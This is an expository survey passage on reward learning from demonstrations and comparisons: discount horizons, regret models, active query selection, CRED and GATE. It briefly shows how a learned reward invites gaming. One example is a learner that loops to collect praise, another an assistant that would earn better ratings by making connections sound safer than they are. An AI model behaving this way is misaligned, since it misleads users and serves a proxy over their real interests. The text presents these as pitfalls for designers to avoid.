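She may not discount the future by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically. In a simple version, a reward $t$ steps ahead keeps $1/(1+t)$ of its weight, which is 50% at one step and 9% at ten. No constant factor matches both figures. A factor of 0.5 gives 50% at one step but only 0.1% at ten, and a factor of 0.79 gives 9% at ten steps but 79% at one.

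### Restrictions that rule out the false railcard

Skalse and Abate note that the shaping problem disappears if the learner considers only reward functions that reward a single transition, meaning one particular move from one situation to another. This would exclude the false railcard reward, but also the true one, because card A brings reward both when the woman takes it and on every trip afterwards. The restriction suits tasks where only reaching the goal counts.

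Requiring the reward to depend only on the situation and the action helped when the dynamics changed, but it doesn't help here because the false reward already has that form. It gives −2.5 for taking card B and 2.5 for keeping it.

Two other restrictions would work in this example. The designer could make the reward depend only on which card she holds after her choice, so taking card B would earn the same as keeping it. Or the designer could limit every reward to between −1 and 1. By the same arithmetic, no shaping within those limits can make card B look better than card A at any discount factor. But the designer has to know that her true rewards fall within the limits.

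### Assuming a shorter horizon on purpose

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner often does better when it assumes a planning horizon shorter than the person's true one, which is unexpected given the results above.

Their explanation is overfitting. Suppose the assistant has seen the woman take one train to Lyon through Dijon. If it assumes she looks only a step ahead, it has to explain the choice by something about that train. If it assumes she looks a week ahead, it could also explain the choice by a liking for any later event on that route. With few demonstrations, a longer horizon therefore allows more explanations that fit the data but are wrong about her other choices.

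Xu and colleagues put this into a bound. Let $\gamma_0$ be the expert's true discount factor and $\hat\gamma$ the smaller one that the learner uses, both to infer the reward and to act on it. The learner sees $N$ of the expert's choices in a task with $|S|$ situations and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value it loses compared with the expert is at most

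$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

$|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor $\hat\gamma$. As $\hat\gamma$ rises towards $\gamma_0$, the error from having little data (the left-hand term) grows, and the error from planning over too short a horizon (the right-hand term) falls to zero. The best $\hat\gamma$ can therefore be lower than the true value, $\gamma_0$.

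The bound is too loose to locate the best $\hat\gamma$. With $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, the value used in the experiments, the loss cannot exceed $100R_{\max}$, and at $\hat\gamma = 0.9$ the right-hand term alone is $90R_{\max}$. Xu and colleagues also prove that only one policy can be optimal when $\hat\gamma = 0$ and that the number rises steeply as $\hat\gamma$ approaches 1. But they make the strong assumption that the same action earns the most immediate reward in each situation under every reward function considered. Without that assumption, any policy can be optimal even at $\hat\gamma = 0$, because the learner can attach a reward to each action it saw.

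The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Xu and colleagues tested two standard IRL algorithms on four simulated tasks. Two were grids with rewards only at a few goals. The easier grid had 4 goals among 100 squares, and the harder one had 6 among 225. In the other two tasks, the reward depended on nearby objects, either as a weighted sum or in a more complicated way. They counted the situations in which the learner's action differed from the expert's.

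The researchers chose the discount factor by cross-validation. The learner set aside a fifth of the expert's choices and drew 20 candidate discount factors between 0 and 0.99. For each candidate, it inferred a reward from the other four fifths, worked out the best policy, and checked how well that policy predicted the set-aside choices. It kept the discount factor and reward whose policy made the fewest errors. The researchers repeated this in ten random environments per task.

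In all four tasks and with both algorithms, the best discount factor was below the true one, whatever the amount of data. All the candidates were below 0.99, so the search couldn't have picked a longer horizon, but Xu and colleagues also ran the learner with the true factor, and it made more errors. Cross-validation did almost as well as an idealized method that could check its answers against the expert in every situation.

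The best discount factor was high with the fewest demonstrations, fell sharply as more arrived, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations, a long horizon helps the learner extend what it saw to neighbouring situations, and this benefit outweighs the overfitting. So a designer has to test several horizons rather than assume that five minutes of teaching calls for a short one.

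These results don't contradict the railcard example, because Xu and colleagues always use a learned reward with the same discount factor and in the same environment as when they learned it. The assistant in the example would also have chosen card A if it had kept planning with a discount factor of 0.5. It went wrong when the designer combined the learned reward with a different horizon.

Keeping the pair together doesn't make the reward correct, though. Suppose the woman plans with a discount factor of 0.9 and buys a card that costs 1 point and then saves 1 point on each later trip. The card is worth $-1 + 9 = 8$ to her. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 values it at $-1 + 1 = 0$, so it may conclude that she bought the card because she enjoys owning railcards by 8 points. It then predicts this purchase perfectly, but it would also buy a card that costs 1 point and saves nothing,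 which it values at $-1 + 8 = 7$. The experiments counted matching actions in the original environment, which wouldn't reveal this mistake.

Assuming a short horizon is therefore a reasonable way to reproduce someone's behaviour in a familiar task from limited data. But if the assistant will plan further ahead or in new conditions, the designer needs evidence about the person's patience as well as her preferences.

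### People with the same preferences and different patience

Such evidence could come from a second person. Suppose the woman's husband values the railcards as she does but plans with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the false reward he would take card B, so if he takes card A, the learner can reject that reward. This works only if the learner knows his discount factor. Otherwise, it can keep the false reward and conclude that his discount factor is also below 0.7.

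Cao and colleagues showed that two known discount factors can identify a reward up to a constant. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward but whose discount factors are unknown. Their example is intensive care doctors who all want their patients to recover but take them off ventilators at different speeds. A doctor who does it quickly gives more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition.

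Yao and colleagues show that a learner using the wrong discount factors may find no reward that explains every expert's behavior, or exactly one, which may be false. Finding none is better because it exposes the mistake. This outcome is more likely with more experts, because each additional expert adds $nk$ equations but only $n$ unknowns, where $n$ is the number of situations and $k$ is the number of actions.

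The researchers tested this in three small simulated worlds with three experts each. In the first, the experts traded the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. In the second, they chose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. In the third, they had to risk falling off a cliff to approach a large reward. The researchers tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In all three worlds, only the true combination allowed a reward function that could explain every expert's behavior.

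When Yao and colleagues removed one expert from the first world, the remaining two weren't enough. Every combination of discount factors had a reward that fitted, and about 40% of these rewards generalized badly to new tasks.

They also developed two algorithms that learn the reward and the discount factors together, one for experts who always act optimally and one for noisily rational experts. The first looks for a reward and a set of discount factors that make each expert's choices clearly better than the alternatives wherever the experts can be told apart. Adding discount factors to the older method for optimal experts can fail because it sometimes gives the same factor to people who behave differently.

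This table gives the error of each learned reward on new tasks, where zero is perfect.

| Algorithm | Size against chance | Near against far | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| For optimal experts | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.0 |
| For noisily rational experts | 0.21 | 0.040 | 0.0 |

The algorithm for optimal experts recovered the order of the discount factors but not their exact values. That is enough to tell who is more patient, but not to plan on anyone's behalf at a chosen horizon. The one large error came from a wrong reward for the starting situation.

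All of this assumes that the experts want the same things. If a couple disagreed about hotels, the method might attribute their disagreement to differences in patience. Getting several horizons from one person may be safer. Yao and colleagues mention a health app whose users can set goals for less than a year, one to two years, or longer. A travel assistant could similarly ask the woman to book once as if only this trip mattered and once with the whole year in mind, although nobody has tested whether people can switch horizons on request without also changing what they value.

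### What a comparison of two short clips reflects

Many systems learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and says which she prefers. The learner then has to decide whether her answer concerns only what happened in the clips or also what will happen next.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, report that nearly all recent work assumed the narrower reading. It adds up the reward in each clip, $G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$, and applies the softmax with $\beta = 1$ to the two totals, so the probability that she prefers clip 1 is

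$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}.$$

They propose that people judge clips by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward still available from situation $s$. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big(G + V^*(s_n)\big),$$

and the probability that she prefers clip 1 is

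$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)}}.$$

For example, a traveller might lose 1 point for every step until she gets home. If she starts five stops away, the best available total is −5. In one clip she moves two stops closer, and in the other she moves two stops further away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the older model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The clip that moves closer ends where the best remaining total is −3, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The other ends where the best remaining total is −7, so its regret is 4. The regret model gives the better clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

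Knox and colleagues also give a case where the two models rank two clips in opposite orders. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is -1 for a scrape and -50 for a crash.

| Clip | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 50 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | 0 |

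The summed-reward model gives the speeding car a 73% chance of being preferred, because nothing bad has happened yet. The regret model gives the escape a nearly 100% chance.

To test this, Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between clips from a grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that served people's interests better. They also prove that a learner with unlimited comparisons generated by regret can recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Comparisons generated by summed reward don't guarantee this if people never make mistakes, if routes can have different lengths, or if each clip lasts only one step.

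The regret model also requires the learner to work out the best possible behaviour under every reward it considers. This takes a lot of computation, and Knox and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments. The model assumes as well that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it. A woman who has never taken a night train may not know which of two clips shows the better way to book one.

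A designer doesn't have to choose between the models when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because the models then agree. If the assistant shows her two complete itineraries from the same starting point, it needs to assume less about how far ahead she was looking than if it shows her single legs.

### Taking a verdict for a reward

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the mistake can go unnoticed until the learner plans further ahead. In the journey home, a step in the right direction has a regret of 0 and a step in the wrong direction has a regret of 2. From comparisons of single steps, a learner that assumes summed reward finds only that right steps are worth 2 points more than wrong ones. It might give right and wrong steps rewards of 0 and −2, or of 2 and 0. It would also learn the second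 pair from a teacher who praised every right step and said nothing about the wrong ones.

When the learner is one stop from home, it can finish the journey or keep stepping away and coming back to collect more praise.

| Discount factor | Go home | Go back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 9.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner never goes home. The short-sighted learner does better because the teacher had already considered what would follow when she praised a step. With a discount factor of zero, the learner would take the step she approves of most.

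Another remedy doesn't require a short horizon. The designer can subtract a constant so that the best action in every situation earns exactly 0. Wrong steps then earn −2, and the learner goes home at any discount factor. But it has still learned which steps are right instead of the penalty for travelling, so, like a copied policy, it fails if the line ahead closes.

### Asking before the trip or after it

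When outcomes depend on chance, people can judge either the decision or the result. The summed-reward model can favour a bad decision that happened to turn out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. For these cases, Knox and colleagues replace the clip's actual result with the result to be expected from each action:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards.

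The tight connection from the previous section is worth 10 points to the woman if she catches it and −50 if she misses it. Travellers on this line miss half of their tight connections, so it is worth −20 on average, while a safe itinerary is worth 0. Suppose she watches a clip in which the traveller catches the train.

| Clip | Summed reward | Regret from the actual result | Regret from the expected result |
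|---|---|---|---|
| Tight connection, caught | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Safe itinerary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last column favours the safe itinerary. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can give either kind of judgement, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. They can't test this with their own human data, because nothing in that grid world depended on chance.

The timing of the question may matter for the same reason. If the assistant asks the woman to rate the booking before she travels, her answer depends on what she expects to happen. If she thinks travellers miss only 5% of these connections, she values the booking at $9.5 - 2.5 = 7$ and approves of it. An assistant trained on such ratings would also score better by making connections sound safer than they are.

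If the assistant asks after the trip, her mistaken forecast no longer affects her answer, but luck does. Half the time she will have caught the train and will be pleased with a bad booking. After three such trips, she has an 87.5% chance of having missed at least one train, and a single miss outweighs two catches. She loses an average of 60 points while the assistant waits for those results. If the assistant knows the true odds, it could instead tell her before she books and ask whether she would still take the connection.

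## Choosing which comparison to ask about next

An assistant that asks the woman about a booking before she travels could show her thousands of pairs of itineraries, but it would learn very little from most of them. She may like the two equally and pick one at random, or the assistant may already know which she will choose. Active preference learning is a way of finding the pairs worth showing. It uses preference queries, which are questions about which of two or more options the person prefers.

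One round works like this:

1. The learner starts from its posterior over the weights, usually stored as a large sample of possible sets of weights.
2. It assembles candidate pairs of options.
3. For each pair, it uses the softmax to work out how likely each answer would be under each set of weights.
4. It calculates each pair's information gain, the expected drop in its uncertainty from asking, and shows the person the pair with the highest gain.
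5. It updates the posterior with her answer by Bayes' rule and starts again.

The information gain is the difference between two uncertainties. If $q$ is the answer and $w$ the weights,

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big], \qquad H = -\sum_q P(q)\log_2 P(q).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is how uncertain her answer would still be if the learner knew her weights, averaged over all the weights it considers possible. A good question is therefore one she can answer easily but whose answer the learner finds hard to predict.

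### A question worth half a bit

Suppose a home robot that carries drinks has to learn whether its owner wants it to keep away from people or pass within their reach. Her weight on distance from people is equally likely to be +1 (keep away) or −1 (pass within reach). The robot shows her two paths that differ only in that one stays 2 units further from people.

Under either weight, the softmax with $\beta = 1$ gives the likelier answer a probability of 0.88. The two weights favour opposite paths, so the robot considers both answers equally likely and the first term is 1 bit. The second term is the entropy of an 88/12 split, which is 0.53 bits. The question yields $1 - 0.53 = 0.47$ bits of information.

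If she picks the more distant path, the robot's belief in +1 rises from 50% to 88%, and a second matching answer raises it to 98%. The same question yields less information when repeated, with 0.21 bits the second time and, if the first two answers agree, 0.04 bits the third time.

The table shows how the first question's value depends on the difference between the paths.

| Difference in distance | Probability of the likelier answer | Information gain (bits) |
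|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

A pair can also be easy to answer and still teach the robot nothing. Suppose the robot already knows its owner likes short paths and shows her two paths equally far from people, one much shorter than the other. Both weights predict that she will choose the shorter one, so her answer doesn't change the odds.

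### From ruling out hypotheses to asking easy questions

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a learner generate its own comparisons between ways of driving a car. They used comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or give it a numerical score. The learner chose the question expected to remove the most volume from its space of hypotheses. An answer removes more volume from the hypotheses that made it less likely.

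Two years later, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in that rule. In the robot example, every row of the table removes half the volume on average, including the first, where the two paths are identical. They proved that no question can score higher than one with identical options. The rule had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a more useful one. It could still produce questions that people can't answer. For example, a robot learning how fast its owner wants it to move, and starting with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, would ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

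Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users, and learning was faster with information gain on all four. They then asked 15 people questions about simulated driving and throwing, and 12 people questions about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order, and found the information gain questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, people also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the information gain questions.

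They also tested an "About Equal" button. Their model predicts that the owner would press it 46% of the time for identical paths and 22% for paths that differ by 2 units. When she chooses a path in the second case, she chooses the right one 94% of the time instead of 88%, because she no longer has to guess when she can't tell which is better. The question then yields 0.52 bits of information instead of 0.47.

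The learner can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. If the designer sets a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot should stop after two agreeing answers, because a third question would yield only 0.04 bits. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if the goal is to maximize total information minus total penalty.

### Comparisons, demonstrations and questions about features

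A learner can ask for more than comparisons. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish three kinds of question. In a label query, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show it what to do. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the height matters. Comparisons are closest to label queries because, in both, the learner produces the whole behaviour and the person only judges it.

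To see which kinds of questions people ask, Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 people videos of four tasks and let them ask questions before trying the tasks. The participants asked about 41 questions each in 25 minutes. They asked about features in 82% of the questions, for a verdict on an action in 14%, and for a demonstration in 4%. Most were yes-or-no questions. Participants often held up an object or acted out a movement while asking, which let them refer to features that are hard to name.

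In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink, and the robot asked two scripted questions about each task. The last two columns show how many people ranked each kind of question first.

| Kind of question | Example | Time to answer | Smartest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
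| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

The ranking for smartness was statistically significant, but the one for ease was not. The robot asked only one kind of question about each task, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Feature queries took longer mostly because a few people misunderstood them. Without those people, the average was 4.1 seconds.

A quick answer can also leave something out. One participant said yes to the robot's way of pouring cereal, then wrote in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to understand answers such as "sometimes". They also note that people in earlier studies ignored some of a robot's questions, especially ones they thought were bad.

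### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) points out that good demonstrations are hard to get from people operating a robot, while comparisons alone are an inefficient way to learn a reward with many dimensions. A common solution is to start with a few demonstrations and then refine the learned reward with comparison questions.

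The demonstrations may have taught the learner something false. A person who guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee may watch a laptop closely and pay little attention to how close the arm passes to people. The learner then treats her inattention as evidence about what she wants. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu proposed a method that finds such gaps in attention and directs questions at them.

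The first step sorts the features into three groups. A statistical test from the researchers' earlier work uses the variance in the demonstrations to find features that matter but that the person covered badly. A language model identifies features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table, by majority vote over ten answers per feature.

The second step changes the learner's belief separately for each group of features. The learner keeps what the demonstrations taught it about the well-covered features. For the badly covered ones, it discards what it learned and treats all values as equally plausible. For the irrelevant ones, it assumes weights close to zero, with more confidence when more of the votes agreed.

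The home robot shows why discarding helps. Suppose careless demonstrations have left it 90% sure that its owner wants it close to people, when she wants it to keep away. One correct answer to the question about the two paths raises its belief in the truth from 10% to 45%, and a second raises it to 86%. If the robot had first reset the odds to even, the same answers would have raised that belief to 88% and then 98%. Without the reset, the robot is also less likely to ask the question, because the expected information gain is 0.19 bits instead of 0.47. After the reset, a robot that chooses questions by ordinary information gain favours those about the neglected feature without any special rule.

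In the last step, the robot tells the person in words which feature it is unsure about and asks her to focus on it when comparing the two paths. Habibian and colleagues had instead tried to convey this through the choice of options.

Merker and colleagues tested the reset in two simulated scenes, in which an arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, then answered questions. The score was the true reward of the 20 paths that the learner rated highest, scaled by the range of available rewards. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the method scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four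 questions when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full method. Much of the gain therefore came from discarding misleading evidence about features that matter.

The study with people used the coffee scene. Twelve participants each completed four conditions, with or without the reset and with or without the explanation. In each condition they did two tasks, one where the earlier teaching had neglected the laptop and one where it had neglected the person, and answered ten questions per task. A simulated teacher gave the flawed demonstrations, so every task started from the same belief.

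| | Mean workload (0–100) | Gain in learned reward over neither |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | – |
| Reset only | 25.1 | 1.36 |
| Explanation only | 17.6 | 1.55 |
| Both | 17.2 | 5.84 |

The last column is in standard deviations of the paired differences. All three gains were statistically significant, and the gain from the two changes together was larger than the sum of their separate gains. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. But participants didn't feel that explained questions better covered what mattered, and their overall rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference. One participant liked balancing the features herself, and another was unsure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the rest.

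The researchers gave the learner the true list of neglected features, so these results show what the method can do when the diagnosis is correct. They had also told participants to keep the mug away from the laptop, so once the robot asked them to focus on the laptop, participants only had to see which path was further from it. A woman who is asked to focus on departure times still has to work out how much she cares about them.

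Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of 12 other people who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Answering questions was much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

### Inventing the situation for a question

Sometimes no pair in the current environment would help. In the forest where the green mushrooms are exactly the spotted ones, comparing any pair yields zero bits about how to divide the credit between the two features. But the learner could draw a patch with a solid green mushroom and a spotted red one and ask which the guide would take. If the two divisions in the earlier example are equally likely, that question yields 0.41 bits.

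*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) introduces CRED, a method based on this idea. In an inner loop, the learner draws many sets of weights from its posterior, keeps a few that differ strongly, and plans the best route for each, assuming those weights are true. It then looks for the pair of routes with the highest information gain. In an outer loop, it changes the environment, for instance by turning a stretch of grass into gravel, and runs the inner loop again. A statistical model of the results so far predicts which changes are worth trying next.

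Villin and colleagues also let the learner choose the conditions, but their expert had to demonstrate the task in each one. Here the person only compares two routes on a picture, so the place shown doesn't have to exist.

The 2025 tests checked whether the learned rewards worked in environments not used for learning. In the first, the learner's questions started from one 15-by-15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass, and the researchers tested its rewards on three other grids. In the second, it learned on an artificial network of 9 junctions, and the researchers tested it on real streets from OpenStreetMap, which had a much wider range of distances and travel times. Ten simulated users with different weights answered the questions. The table shows the percentage of the achievable reward that each method lost in the new environments.

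| How the learner generated its routes | New grids | Real streets |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Near its current best guess | 6.32 | 0.62 |
| Near its best guess, in invented environments | 4.77 | 3.49 |
| From strongly differing weights, in one environment | 4.54 | 1.72 |
| From strongly differing weights, in invented environments (CRED) | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Neither half of CRED, used alone, did better than random routes. Invented environments help when the routes in them reflect different preferences, but those preferences lead to different routes only in some environments. CRED's advantage over every other method was statistically significant on the grids but not on the streets, where random routes already lost only a third of a percent, leaving little to improve.

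A fuller version, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), added a moon lander and a robot carrying coffee over a cluttered table. In all three simulated tasks, CRED's learned rewards had the highest correlation with the true rewards over a range of feature values. Replacing the guided search with randomly drawn environments gave worse results in every case except one. On the delivery task, random routes in random environments did about as well as CRED.

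People found those random routes harder to judge. In a study with 25 participants, each person answered only six questions per task and method. This table gives the median correlation with the true reward.

| Method | Carrying coffee | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes, random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Routes near the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All these differences from CRED were significant, except for random routes in the coffee task. Participants also rated CRED's questions the easiest to answer. The researchers had told participants what to avoid, such as electronics or asphalt, but scored the results against exact weights for every feature. Some of the error on the delivery route may therefore have arisen because participants weighed distance against grass differently from the researchers' formula.

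CRED needs a lot of computation because it has to plan a new route for each set of weights in each environment it evaluates. It also assumes that the person's real preferences carry over to the invented situation. The woman may choose between two imaginary ferries on comfort alone, then worry about seasickness when she has to book a real one.

### When the learner asks and still gets it wrong

**A feature is missing.** If the assistant has no feature for quiet carriages, two trains that differ only in this way have identical feature values. The expected information gain from comparing them is zero bits, so the assistant never asks the woman about them, even though her answers could reveal the missing feature. A designer can check for this by occasionally showing her such a pair anyway and seeing whether she keeps picking the same kind of train. If the model is right that she is equally likely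 to pick either one, the probability that she picks the same kind five times out of five is about 6%.

A related problem is that a weighted sum can be too simple even when it includes all the relevant features. A woman may mind changing trains only when she has luggage. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear reward model stopped improving before predicting 90% of preferences correctly, while a Gaussian process, which can fit curved and interacting effects, kept improving. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, by Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, had earlier proposed such models as an alternative to the weighted sum.

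Flexible models need more answers, though. In the 2026 simulations, reaching 90% took 958 questions chosen at random, 563 chosen by information gain, and 413 chosen by a method that also looked ahead. Even 413 questions are far too many for a five-minute lesson.

A learner that models preferences with a neural network can't easily draw the sample of plausible networks it needs to calculate the gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) draws this sample by varying a few combinations of the network's parameters instead of the whole network. The paper reports that this is much faster than four existing methods and doesn't require more answers than they do.

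**The explanation focuses attention too narrowly.** In Merker and colleagues' simulations, explained questions about a single neglected feature improved the learned reward at first and then made it worse. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so as the answers made the learner surer of the named feature, the weights on the others had to shrink. The answers didn't show how the person would balance the named feature against the rest. When this failure occurs, the robot starts neglecting something it used to do well. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation to more features as the first one becomes clear, but they haven't tested this.

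Explanations without the reset also levelled off below the standard method in simulation, although they helped the human participants. The simulated person already paid equal attention to everything without an explanation, so an explanation could only take information away. Real people probably don't spread their attention so evenly, but they may also ignore the request. If a participant picks a path because it keeps the cup upright, a learner that assumes she considered only the laptop will draw the wrong conclusion.

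When the test wrongly flagged a well-covered feature, the learner discarded good evidence and started behind a version with the correct list. It caught up only after the answers had replaced that evidence.

**The answers are noisier than the learner assumes.** If the home robot assumes its owner is right 88% of the time but she is right only 73% of the time, it will be 98% sure after two agreeing answers when it should be 88% sure. Asking some questions twice would expose the error, because someone who is right 88% of the time contradicts herself on 21% of repeated questions, compared with 39% for someone who is right 73% of the time. The repeats have to be far enough apart that the owner doesn't answer from memory.

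Bıyık and colleagues show how to learn how reliably the person answers and the smallest difference she can notice, along with her weights. In the simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, every method needed more questions when answers were noisier, but the relative advantage of choosing questions over asking them at random grew.

**The answer changes no decision.** Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether arriving before noon is worth 25 or 35 euros to the woman, and the morning trains on her line never cost more than 20 euros extra. It will book the morning train either way. If it always asks the most informative question, it may still ask about a 30-euro difference, though the answer won't affect the booking. A sign of this problem is that the assistant's uncertainty keeps falling while its plans stay the same.

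An early system showed that reducing uncertainty is an unreliable guide to choosing questions. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained several reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. It reports that this rule made performance worse in some tasks, and names the expected value of the information from an answer as a better criterion.

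*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which the designer first decides when two reward functions count as equivalent, for example when they rank all behaviours in the same order. The learner then chooses questions that distinguish between groups of equivalent rewards and ignores differences within a group. This method did better than ordinary information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task that involved transfer to a new setting, and a language task with real data.

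The designer's definition of equivalence has to cover the tasks the learner will face later. On the woman's usual line, 25 and 35 euros are equivalent. If she moves to a city where the morning train costs 30 euros more, the two values lead to different bookings, and the assistant has no basis for choosing between them because it skipped the question that would have distinguished them.

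## Asking questions in ordinary language

An assistant with no feature for quiet carriages will never pick a comparison that shows a traveller likes them. It could find out in one exchange if it asked what had spoiled her last trip and understood the answer. A language model can ask such questions and understand the answers, so the designer no longer has to list every feature beforehand, and a question doesn't have to be a choice between two options.

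The drawback is that the designer can no longer see what the learner believes. The learners in earlier sections stored a posterior over weights, so the designer could look up the probability that she hates early flights. A language model has only the conversation transcript and whatever its network computes from it. Unless the designer makes the model's beliefs explicit, they can be inferred only from what it asks and recommends next.

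### A conversation and the belief it should produce

Suppose the assistant is trying to find out what the woman minds most about work trips by rail. It starts by giving a 30% probability each to price, changing trains and early starts, and leaves 10% for anything not on that list. This table shows how those probabilities change over four questions. Each cell shows how likely that column's possibility is after her answer and, in brackets, the assumed chance that she would give that answer if the possibility were true. Only the ratios between the bracketed numbers in a row affect the updated probabilities.

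| Question | Her answer | Price | Changes | Early starts | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would spoil the trip | Arriving too tired to work | 7% (0.05) | 27% (0.2) | 53% (0.4) | 13% (0.3) |
| What tired her last time | People on the phone all the way | 2% (0.05) | 9% (0.05) | 36% (0.1) | 53% (0.6) |
| The 6:00 with a quiet carriage, or the 9:00 without | The 6:00 | 2% (0.5) | 8% (0.5) | 6% (0.1) | 84% (0.9) |
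| Whether quiet is worth 20 euros more | Yes, if the company pays | <1% (0.1) | 4% (0.3) | 3% (0.3) | 92% (0.6) |

The second answer identifies "something else" as noise. A learner without that column would have been 76% sure at this point that early starts were the problem. After her third answer, its leading explanation would have been changing trains, at 49%, although she never mentioned changes.

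Her last answer also includes a condition that is missing from the percentages. She would pay for quiet when her company covers the bill, so the assistant still doesn't know what she would do on a family holiday.

### Five minutes of questions from GPT-4

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model questions a person and a language model then predicts the person's decisions from the transcript. GPT-4 did both jobs in the main experiments. It either invented an example for the person to judge, asked a yes-or-no question, or asked an open question. In early trials, the researchers also let people chat freely with the model, but it tended to repeat itself or to follow the latest remark and lose track of the task.

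The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one method in one domain. They were asked which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like email addresses. Afterwards they judged a fixed set of 16 articles, 28 bread scenarios or 54 strings. For comparison, some participants spent their five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences, which GPT-4 used as its prompt. In the article domain, two more groups rated existing articles. The score was the change in the probability that the model assigned to each person's actual answer once it had information about them.

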